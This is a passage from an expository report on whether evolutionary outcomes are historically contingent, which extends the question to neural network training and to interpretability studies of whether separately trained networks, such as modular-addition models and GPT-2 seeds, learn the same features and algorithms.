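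The critics are right, however, that the trait is not rare in itself. *E. coli* can evolve it easily when citrate is its main food, so the old rule that the species can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present is at least weakly contingent. Their argument about K-12 also supports Beatty more than they suggest. Minnich and Hovde deny that the trait depends on rare earlier mutations, but if one strain would evolve it quickly in every flask and the other did so in only one of twelve, the outcome depends causally on the ancestor, even if each strain is fairly predictable by itself. The trait has not evolved again in Lenski's flasks in the two decades since, so waiting for more cases can't settle the matter.

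### Whether selection can erase history

The twelve populations also allowed a direct test of causal dependence. Michael Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each population after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each clone, and gave them the sugar maltose instead of glucose. At first the clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose. After 1,000 generations, selection had made them much more alike in fitness, rather as in Beatty's bowl.

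Other experiments of this type had similar results for fitness, but the effects of history often remained in the genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports this contrast in viruses. History sometimes also affected what the organisms could do. Blount and colleagues note that *E. coli* strains from different hosts adapted to a glucose medium at significantly different rates. They conclude that selection is less able to make populations alike the longer they have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed.

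An outcome can depend on history and still be repeatable. Suppose that mutation B is useful only in cells that already have mutation A, an example of what biologists call epistasis. If A is common and always useful, every population will acquire A and then B. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both frequent dependence on earlier mutations and extreme similarity between populations. Outcomes become hard to repeat when A is rare, or when several mutations could take its place and each makes different later changes useful.

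### Replaying the evolution of proteins

Experiments with bacteria cover only a few decades. To study older events, biologists compare the proteins of living species, infer the probable sequence of an ancestral protein, and make it in the laboratory. Tyler Starr, Lora Picton and Joseph Thornton did this in 2017 with an ancestor of the proteins through which vertebrate cells respond to steroid hormones. The ancestral protein attached to one DNA sequence, and a descendant evolved to attach to a different one. Starr and colleagues varied four positions in the part that touches the DNA. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, giving 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations.

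More than 800 of the alternatives performed the new function at least as well as the combination that actually evolved, in chemically different ways. Beatty could only guess at the number of functionally equivalent solutions when he asked whether anyone could rule them out. Still, only about half a percent of all the combinations worked. Those that did all needed earlier mutations elsewhere in the protein that did nothing to improve the new function, much like the earlier mutations in the citrate population. The alternatives that evolution could easily reach depended on its starting point.

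Starr and colleagues mapped what was possible, but didn't let the protein evolve. In 2021, Victoria Xie and colleagues evolved proteins from the BCL-2 family, which help control whether a cell dies. They started with several ancestral proteins of different ages, ran several replicates from each, and selected them all for the same changes to which other proteins they bind. Differences between replicates with the same starting protein must be due to chance. Any additional difference between replicates with different starting proteins is due to history. The experiment can therefore separate Beatty's two versions of contingency.

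Chance and history both had an effect, but the effect of history grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins and eventually exceeded that of chance. Under strong, identical selection, distantly related proteins acquired almost none of the same mutations, but they still evolved the binding that the researchers had selected for. The experiment is therefore good evidence that protein sequences are contingent, but much weaker evidence that their functions are.

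### Convergence and traits that evolved once

Nobody can run such experiments for millions of years, but separate lineages in nature have often faced similar conditions. On the Caribbean islands of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, *Anolis* lizards have repeatedly evolved into the same types. No species lives on more than one of these islands, yet each island has short-legged lizards that creep along twigs and rely on camouflage, and long-legged lizards that run on tree trunks and the ground. Researchers have chased the lizards along rods of different widths to measure their speed and agility, and the results are good evidence that the differences in build are adaptations.

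Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergence. Simon Conway Morris takes it as evidence that evolution is largely predictable, because "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he extends the argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two very old groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved rotating tails for swimming. Among plants, many species in dry regions have separately evolved forms of photosynthesis that lose less water, and several unrelated groups in poor, waterlogged soils have evolved leaves that trap insects in a pool of liquid.

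But other traits, such as the elephant's trunk, have evolved only once. *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies* (Wong 2019) argues that these traits are evidence for contingency, just as convergence is evidence against it. Wong gives four possible explanations for them: the environment may have been unique, selection may have been weak or inconsistent, there may have been several equally good solutions, or an improbable event such as a chance migration may have been responsible. He thinks biologists could use the ratio of unique to convergent traits to measure how contingent evolution is in a given domain.

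One of his explanations does not help Beatty, however. If trunks evolved only in elephants because no other animals ever faced the same conditions, we cannot tell from this what would happen if others did. The other three explanations make strong contingency more likely.

The proportion is also hard to calculate. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals. That is impressive if six lineages had the opportunity, but not if five hundred did, and nobody knows the number. It is also unclear what counts as the same trait. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both pull grubs out of wood, but woodpeckers use their beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. Whether they count as convergent depends on whether we compare what they do or how they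 do it.

Blount and colleagues report that closely related species evolve similar traits more often than distantly related ones do, and more often use the same genes. This trend is clearer, although it has exceptions, and it fits the experiments with bacteria and proteins. It also means that some convergence depends on history. The *Anolis* lizards on different islands share a body plan and a way of developing, and a replay of evolution that began without these lizards might have produced no twig-dwelling lizards. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and its animals came to include flightless parrots and ground-foraging bats.

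### The genetic code

The genetic code is a harder case because it is nearly universal and very old, and there is no second origin of life to compare it with. Cells read DNA and RNA in groups of three bases called codons. There are 64 codons, and almost all organisms use the same table to translate each one into one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal. Crick suggested in 1968 that the table might be a "frozen accident". Codons could have acquired their meanings partly by chance and then become entrenched, in Raerinne's sense, once many proteins depended on the table.

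The table is not random, though. Codons that differ by one base often stand for the same amino acid or for chemically similar ones, so a mistake in copying or reading usually does little harm. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the code with a million alternatives that kept its groups of codons but reassigned the amino acids among them at random. When they accounted for some mistakes being more common than others, only one alternative limited the damage better. This suggests that selection shaped the code, though the pattern could also have arisen because new amino acids took over codons from similar older ones.

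There are 20 × 19 × … × 1, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to assign 20 amino acids to 20 groups of codons. If one in a million of these is better than the actual code, roughly two trillion are better. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single better code in the sample and one measure of damage. But it illustrates how strong selection for a function can be compatible with an enormous number of ways to perform it.

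The code has not frozen completely either. In human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food, the codon UGA stands for an amino acid instead of a stop signal. In some yeasts, CUG stands for serine instead of leucine. The mitochondrial change fits Crick's explanation, because human mitochondria make only 13 proteins from their own DNA, so a change in the code can damage far fewer proteins there. In 2025 Wesley Robertson, Jason Chin and colleagues reported a strain of *E. coli* that uses only 57 codons. They had to make about 100,000 changes to its DNA to remove the other seven. Other codes are therefore chemically possible, but it is very difficult for one to evolve into another by natural selection.

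### Whether a repeatable outcome would be a law

The evidence supports Beatty more on the details of evolution than on its general direction. Populations under the same conditions usually improve in similar ways, but through different mutations. Complex new traits can depend on earlier changes that most populations lack, and history matters more as lineages grow apart. Strong contingency is therefore a matter of degree, as Beatty allowed, and we can't assign a single degree to evolution as a whole. Wong similarly argues that a claim about contingency must specify the range of evolutionary scenarios it covers. Larger cells evolved in all twelve of Lenski's populations, but the experiment covered only one strain of bacteria, one food and one routine of daily transfers.

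Whether a generalization about a repeatedly evolved trait is a law depends on why the trait keeps evolving. If physics or geometry allows nothing else, the generalization is lawlike, but not distinctively biological by Beatty's standard. If the trait keeps evolving because lineages inherited the same genes and ways of developing, the regularity depends on an ancestor that might never have existed. A defender of biological laws needs cases in which selection leads very different organisms to the same result, and that result does not follow from physics alone.

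Mariscal (2014), in *Universal Biology*, proposes a test of this kind, accepting a biological generalization as universal only if its justification uses principles of evolution but no contingent facts about life on Earth. He thinks some generalizations can pass because life anywhere must solve certain problems, such as copying its hereditary material faithfully, and there may be few ways to solve them. The test is good, but the protein experiments give reason to doubt that the solutions will always be few. Generalizations about what organisms achieve are more likely to be universal than generalizations about the structures they use. For example, organisms on other planets that depend on heredity might also evolve ways of limiting copying errors, but they probably would not use our genetic code.

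As with the genetic code, biologists have no second origin of Mendel's law to compare with the first. They generally think that meiosis, on which the law depends, evolved once, and that animals, plants and fungi all inherited it from a shared ancestor. No experiment has come close to evolving meiosis again from scratch, so nobody knows whether another history would have led to even segregation. A replay would be better evidence about how the law arose than about whether it will last, and Raerinne thinks the dispute should rest on whether it will last. Biologists can study that by looking at how selection maintains even segregation today.

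## How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Nobody can rerun the origin of the genetic code or of meiosis, but researchers can train a neural network from scratch as many times as their budget allows. Trained networks are therefore a good test case for Beatty's argument, if training resembles evolution in the ways the argument depends on.

### What training does

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units, called neurons after the cells they loosely resemble. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total. In a common design, it passes on zero instead if the total is negative. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

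Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x + y), h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.

If both inputs are 1, then h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0, as it should be. These weights are easy to choose by hand, but nobody could choose the billions of weights in a large language model that way. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones.

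The gradient of the loss consists of its slopes with respect to each weight, which show how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss.

If a model has a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², the loss is lowest when w is 3. The slope is 2(w − 3), so at w = 0 it is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step takes w to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. With a step size above 1, each step would overshoot and leave w further from 3 than before.

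Researchers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. A number called the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the batches.

### Where the two processes differ

Selection and gradient descent both work by small local improvements, and the resemblance can be mathematical. Buckman notes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. In Woodward's example, the frequency q of a harmful allele changes by −spq²/(1 − sq²) in one generation. Mean fitness is m = 1 − sq², whose slope with respect to q is −2sq, so the change in q is pq/(2m) times the slope. This has the same form as gradient descent, except that the population moves up the slope of fitness, while a network moves down the slope of the loss.

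But the "step size" pq/2m depends on how much variation the population has. If either allele is missing, the step is zero however steep the slope, and the population has to wait for a random mutation. Gradient descent instead calculates which way to move and updates a single network. Chance enters training mainly through the initial weights and the selection of batches.

*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) suggests that the random initial weights are a pool of variation from which training selects, though nothing replenishes the pool later. The comparison is strained, because training also changes the weights it "selects", so a useless pattern can become a useful one. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah makes a similar suggestion in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he describes as a rough note. He thinks, with low confidence,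 that many neurons sometimes start to detect similar things early in training, until one does it best and the others shift to different tasks. An allele that loses out disappears from the gene pool instead of taking on a different function.

The loss also differs from fitness. Researchers specify the loss function before training begins, and it normally stays the same throughout a run. Natural selection has no objective specified in advance, and the traits that make an organism fit depend on its surroundings, including other evolving organisms. Even with a fixed loss function, two networks with the same loss can behave differently on new examples, because the loss measures performance only on the training examples.

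The last difference is that researchers can repeat a training run. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since researchers can record every weight and gradient. If arithmetic were exact, the same program, data and seed would produce the same network again. But computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a rerun may drift away from the original. Even so, rerunning training is much closer to replaying Gould's tape than reviving frozen bacteria is.

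| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | New mutations in every generation | Initial weights and order of data |
| What changes | A population whose members inherit traits | Usually one network, without parents or offspring |
| Objective | None written down; fitness depends on changing surroundings | A loss fixed in advance |
| Repeating a run | Only roughly, from similar organisms | Almost exactly, from recorded conditions |

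### Beatty's premises applied to networks

Beatty wrote about living things, and this report extends his argument to networks. His first premise separates distinctively biological generalizations from those of mathematics, physics and chemistry. That line is harder to draw for networks, because a training run is itself a calculation. Given the initial weights, the data, their order and the update rule, the final weights follow by arithmetic. Sober believed that behind Mendel's law there is a longer conditional without exceptions, but nobody can list its conditions. For a network we can list every condition, but the resulting conditional is pure mathematics and describes only one run.

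The relevant generalizations cover many training runs, for example that language models of a certain design learn to represent a certain concept. In practice these generalizations are empirical, because they depend on what people have written and nobody knows how to derive them from a description of the training text.

Applied to networks, Beatty's second premise becomes the claim that every generalization distinctive of networks describes an outcome of training. This is less plausible than the original premise. Some generalizations hold because of how people designed the networks. Olah points out that convolutional networks, which process images, use the same weights in every part of an image because their designers built them to, whereas evolution itself produced repeated body segments. Other generalizations describe how training proceeds rather than its outcome. A defender of the premise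 could count design as a second source of contingent outcomes, but the generalizations about how training proceeds would still be exceptions.

The third premise is that these outcomes are contingent. Weak contingency is easy to show by training the single weight again with the loss (w − 5)². The weight moves from 3 to 5, and anything that was true because w was 3 stops being true. The same happens in large networks through what Buckman describes as "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on one skill ruins performance on another. But a network's weights stay as they are unless someone trains it further, whereas a population of organisms has no comparable way to stop evolving. A regularity in a finished network is therefore easy to destroy deliberately, but it can also last as long as the file that stores the weights.

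Whether training is strongly contingent depends on what we count as the starting point. If the starting point includes the random seed, it leads to the same network each time, apart from rounding differences, so the outcome depends on its history but is predictable. If the starting point includes only the network's design, the data and the loss, the seed plays the role of random mutation in Beatty's account, and different seeds may lead to different outcomes. The second choice gives the better comparison, because Beatty did not include future mutations in the starting point.

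Gradient descent can reach different solutions from different starting points. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has two lowest points, w = 1 and w = −1, where it is zero. If w starts at 0.5, the slope is −1.5, so a step size of 0.1 takes it to 0.65 and eventually to 1. If it starts at −0.5, it ends at −1 instead. Experiments have to determine whether the choice of random seed makes an important difference in real networks.

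Beatty's fourth premise, that laws describe what nature necessitates, is about laws in general, so it applies unchanged to trained networks. His argument therefore gives some reason to deny that generalizations about what training produces are laws, to the extent that other seeds or further training would produce something else. It gives no such reason to deny that generalizations about how training works are laws.

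### Different weights, same function

Functional equivalence, one of Beatty's sources of strong contingency, is very common in networks. If we swap h₁ and h₂ in the two-unit network, along with their weights, the output stays the same, because the order in which we add their contributions doesn't matter. A layer of n different hidden units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and the network computes the same function with any of them. Three units have 6 orders, and a hundred have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷.

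Reordering the units changes only their numbering. Every unit still receives the same inputs, processes them in the same way and has the same effect on the output. If we reorder the initial weights and train on the same data, the final weights come out reordered in the same way. A statement such as "one unit detects when both inputs are on" is true of every ordering or of none, so the huge number of orderings is not evidence of contingency. The trillions of alternatives to the genetic code are different, because they would give codons different meanings.

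Rescaling is another way to change weights without changing the function, but it can affect how the network responds to later training. If a unit passes on positive totals unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, we can double its incoming weights and constant and halve its outgoing weights without changing what the network computes. Suppose a network multiplies its input by v and then by w, and we want an input of 1 to give an output of 2. The weights v = 1, w = 1 and the weights v = 10, w = 0.1 both give 1. After one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.01, the first network's output is about 1.04 and the second's is about 3.00.

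The important equivalents are networks that solve a problem by different methods. We can also solve the two-input task with

h₁ = max(0, x − y), h₂ = max(0, y − x), output = h₁ + h₂.

In this network, each hidden unit detects when one input is larger than the other. In the earlier network, one unit added the inputs and the other detected when both were on. We can't turn either network into the other by reordering or rescaling its units.

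| x, y | Output of the first network | Output of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the training examples are the four cases with whole numbers, both networks have zero loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. But they disagree about an input halfway between those cases. If some seeds led to the first network and others to the second, this would be strong contingency of the kind Beatty describes, and it would affect how the trained network behaves on new inputs.

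Different methods can also give the same output for every possible input. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to n one by one gives the same total as calculating n(n + 1)/2. A description of the mechanism has to specify which method is used, even though someone who only uses the result can ignore the difference.

### What researchers take from the comparison

In his note, Olah compares interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, to the work of early anatomists dissecting organisms. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, where he is also a guest, he responds to people who find neural networks disappointing because the rules for building them are simple. He thinks this is like calling evolution boring, since evolution also has simple rules and produces all the complexity of life. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee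 and colleagues, including Olah, 2025) opens with a similar comparison.

The comparison gives researchers a good reason to look inside networks, because knowing the update rule does not tell them what training will build. But the comparison does not tell them whether they will find the same thing in the next network. Olah addresses that question separately, comparing convergent evolution with the way similar features (things in the input that a network detects) appear in different networks. He cautions that the best-known examples of convergence are capabilities, such as flight, whereas similar features are more like two species evolving the same internal chemistry. It would not be surprising if separately trained networks had the same capabilities, since the loss rewards those directly.

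Naomi Saphra studies how language models develop during training. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapts a famous remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Most interpretability researchers ask how a finished network works, while she asks why it came to work that way. This difference is close to the distinction between constitutive and etiological explanations.

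Saphra gives the example of networks that classify images, which often have neurons that respond strongly only to one class, such as cats. If researchers prevent these neurons from forming during training, performance improves. Saphra thinks such neurons may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, meaning that they developed early but no longer matter. Experiments on the finished network can mislead, since switching off a neuron may ruin some ability just because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the network. The test of mutual manipulability has a similar weakness.

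Saphra suggests checking whether a structure and the ability it is supposed to explain arise together. In one type of language model, an internal structure appeared first, and the model then quickly got better at some difficult points of grammar. Timing alone doesn't establish causation, since a third change could have caused both. In her 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra agrees that causal claims require interventions, and that stochastic gradient descent is "not literally biological evolution". Her argument depends only on training leaving behind structures whose role is hard to work out from the finished network, not on a close match between training and evolution.

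The essay also bears on strong contingency. Saphra's co-authors had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that they fell into distinct clusters, which handled new kinds of example differently. One cluster might have contained only slower runs that would eventually join the other. But when the researchers examined earlier stages of training, they found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it, although some other models moved to a better cluster.

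*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) adapts the same remark by Dobzhansky but applies it to the history of network designs. Kaznatcheev and Kording see variation in the many designs published each year, heredity in the features that later papers take from earlier ones, and differential survival in the fact that some features spread while others die out. They compare training to an organism's development. Buckman instead compares training to evolution, and compares a finished model's use of the text in its prompt to what a person learns in a lifetime.

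Kaznatcheev and Kording's favourite examples are inventions that make later changes easier. In 2002, Kording had to write one piece of code to calculate a network's loss and another to calculate the gradients, and a mismatch between them was likely to make the model useless. By 2022, Kaznatcheev needed to write only the first, because software worked out the gradients automatically, so researchers could try a new loss without also rewriting the gradient code. Kaznatcheev and Kording admit that their account is not yet quantitative and that it is unclear whether papers or scientists are the units that evolve. Researchers also choose changes they expect to work. Kaznatcheev and Kording reply that biological variation isn't completely random in its effects either, because development channels it. Development does channel variation, but it doesn't make mutations more likely when they would be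 useful.

Experiments that vary only the random seed can't detect contingency in the history of a network's design. If a thousand networks of the same design turn out alike, the shared design may be the reason, just as *Anolis* lizards on different islands may resemble each other because they share a body plan. Researchers can rerun training, but they can't rerun the decades of research that led to the designs they use.

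### The case for a general theory

Simon and colleagues argue that a general theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is beginning to emerge. They think complexity is the main obstacle, since researchers can measure everything about a network. Rosenberg thought complexity put the laws of biology beyond our reach, but Simon and colleagues believe a network's complexity conceals simple regularities in overall quantities, much as the motion of countless molecules gives a gas a definite pressure. They suggest that learning mechanics could relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology.

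They give five grounds for expecting such a theory. The last column of the table applies Beatty's categories to their examples.

| Ground | Example | What kind of generalization it is |
|---|---|---|
| Some simplified networks have exact solutions | Networks whose units never cut off negative totals tend to pick up the strongest patterns in the data first | Mathematics |
| Very large networks become simpler to describe | With infinitely wide layers, one can describe the population of neurons and ignore individual ones | Mathematics |
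| Some overall quantities follow simple formulas | Scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size, data and computation | Empirical regularity |
| Researchers can separate the effects of training settings | With the right scaling, a step size that suits a small network also suits a large one | Mathematics supported by experiments |
| Similar phenomena appear in very different networks | Image generators of different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise | Empirical regularity |

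Another empirical regularity in trained networks concerns the step size. The loss (w − 3)² has a curvature of 2, so its slope rises by 2 whenever w rises by 1. Training on it is stable only if the step size is below 1, which is 2 divided by the curvature. The loss of a real network has different curvatures in different directions. When researchers calculate the gradient from all the data at once, the largest curvature typically rises during training until it is about 2 divided by the step size, then stays near that value. The stability limit is a theorem, but nobody has fully explained why the curvature rises towards it in realistic networks.

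General principles of training can also make outcomes depend on history. Simon and colleagues describe quantities that training conserves if the steps are very small. In the network that multiplies its input by v and then by w, the conserved quantity is v² − w². If v starts at 10 and w at 0.1, this quantity stays at 99.99, so training can never reach the balanced solution in which v and w are equal. It follows mathematically that the final weights depend partly on the starting ones. Beatty could accept this principle without changing his view of outcomes, because it describes how training works and he exempts mathematics.

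The title of Simon and colleagues' paper is a prediction, and they acknowledge how much is missing. Researchers can't yet reliably predict the exponents in scaling laws from the data and the network's design, and they have found no simple formula for most overall quantities. Of the five grounds, only the similarity between different networks directly challenges the claim that training outcomes are contingent. Simon and colleagues report that networks with different seeds and designs often represent their inputs in similar ways, and more so as they get larger and perform better. But they cite recent evidence that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

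## Whether separately trained networks come out alike

Interpretability researchers call the idea that different networks learn the same things "universality". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposes, as one of three deliberately speculative claims, that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. If the claim is true, researchers might one day have something like a periodic table of features to use on any network. If it is mostly false, they can only study a few important networks one at a time, like biologists in a world where every species has cells with different organelles.

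Olah and colleagues' best example of a feature that recurs across networks is the curve detector, a unit in an image-classifying network that responds to curved lines at a particular angle. They studied these units in InceptionV1 and set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they examined carefully, and some simple features also formed in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. But they called this evidence anecdotal. A unit that detects fur and one that detects a dog's body will often respond to the same pictures, so a correlation between units in two networks doesn't prove that they detect the same thing. Researchers would also have to show that the same weights connect the features in each network. This is easier in small networks trained on arithmetic, where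 people can try to work out the network's whole method.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the design behind most language models, to add in this way with 113 in place of 12. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and they trained it on 30% of them. The network first memorized those sums, and learned to do the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its final method has four steps:

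1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which determines how many times the numbers wind around the circle.
2. It combines the two inputs using the rule cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar rule for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
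4. It adds up these scores for several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 14 × 8 = 112 steps, one short of the 113 in a full turn, so it scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and this wrong answer only about 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

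Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether other networks would use the same method. They trained networks of two designs on seven mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. They proposed a general method in which the network turns each operation into a matrix, a table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. For most groups, several families of matrices would work. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to one family.

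According to Chughtai and colleagues, all the networks used this method, but the random seed affected which families they used. They trained 50 networks on the reorderings of five objects, changing only the seed. Two families were common, three appeared less often and one never appeared. The number of families each network used also varied. They therefore distinguished strong universality, the view that similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the view that networks share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They concluded that their results support only weak universality.

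Unlike the order of the hidden units, the choice of frequency matters to someone using the network. Since 113 is prime, we can turn frequency 14 into frequency 1 by relabelling the numbers, but the user cares about the labels. At frequency 1, the wrong answers that score closest to the correct one are its neighbours, while at frequency 14 they are 8 away. Two networks can therefore both add perfectly and still make different mistakes if damaged.

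### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported a larger difference. They used 59 instead of 113 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed. Attention sets how much each part of a transformer's input affects the others. They called Nanda's method the Clock. It multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers, which ordinary attention can do. The network with fixed attention seemed to use another method, the Pizza, which averages the two points.

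On a twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, as does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies towards 8. On the clock, all three pairs add up to 4, so a midpoint on the line through 2 and 8 indicates that the answer is 4. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The Pizza network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got all of them right.

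Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply between the methods as the strength of attention or the width of the network changed. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method at once. Different initial weights could also change the method, but most of this evidence comes from changing the design. It therefore supports the claim that the outcome depends on the starting conditions more strongly than the claim that the same starting conditions can lead to different methods.

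Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed that the two methods differ. They grouped neurons with the same frequency in some of Zhong's trained networks, rather than studying neurons one by one, and examined the shape that the combined inputs to each group form across all pairs of numbers.

| Design | How the two numbers meet | Method Zhong and colleagues reported | Shape in the first layer |
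|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention | Averaged with equal weight | Pizza | Disc |
| Ordinary attention | Weighted by attention | Clock | Disc |
| Simple network, inputs added | Added together | Not compared | Disc |
| Simple network, inputs side by side | Kept separate | Not compared | Torus, the surface of a doughnut |

They also trained at least 703 networks of these four designs and recorded which pairs of numbers activated each neuron most. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed by only about 0.02. The simple network that adds its inputs differed from the transformers by 0.10 and 0.12.

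This is good evidence that the ordinary transformers do not start with a Clock of the kind Zhong and colleagues described. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that all four designs may be alike, because a disc is a flattened torus. That stretches the meaning of "alike", since the torus takes four coordinates to describe and the disc only two. But the remaining difference comes from how people designed the network to receive its inputs, not from the random seed.

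### One method behind the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all these networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. McCracken and colleagues think each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network combines the frequencies to pick one. The method is approximate because networks use it even with a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors to divide by.

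A network could add correctly without fitting the proposal, which predicts that the number of frequencies increases only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number that replaces 12. We can calculate from their theorem that, for a modulus of 113, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.6 over every wrong one with 90% probability, and that eight are enough for a modulus ten times as large. The number of frequencies in trained networks did increase in roughly this way.

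Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings (adjustable lists of numbers that stand for the inputs) are an exception, because they learn every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or embeddings makes these networks learn only a few, but don't know why.

McCracken and colleagues also report that Stander and colleagues reexamined networks trained on reorderings and found that they used a different method from the one Chughtai and colleagues described. This method uses cosets, sets of operations that are equivalent for some purpose, like numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. McCracken and colleagues believe their account covers this method too, but they have not tested groups between the simplest and the most complex.

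As in Lenski's flasks, how repeatable the outcome is depends on how finely we describe it. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and calls this a robust regularity. The frequencies the networks use vary with the random seed. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks' shared method to a search procedure that programmers can write in different ways. A biologist might similarly say that flight has evolved repeatedly but feathered wings have not.

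### Language models with different seeds

Nobody fully understands how a language model predicts text, so researchers compare parts of models or their overall performance. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured how closely each neuron in one model matched every neuron in another. Only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs.

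Matching single neurons is a demanding test of universality, so this result is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Olah and colleagues had found that networks can spread one feature over several neurons, and that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Two models could therefore represent the same features even if few of their neurons matched. The neurons that did match usually had a clear interpretation. For example, some made the model more or less certain about the next token.

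*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons during training, again in five models. They appeared early and became more common, and over 80% were still universal at the next stage examined. Switching them off significantly increased the loss. They are a minority, but unlike the neurons Saphra described, they are not just vestiges of early training.

Comparisons of overall performance give more evidence that separately trained networks come out alike. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 language models to add to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the initial weights and the order of the data. Most runs followed a very similar course, both in the models' performance and in what they represented about language, but a few were clear outliers. These models are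 tiny by current standards, and few laboratories would pay to train a frontier model ten times to test whether the result holds.

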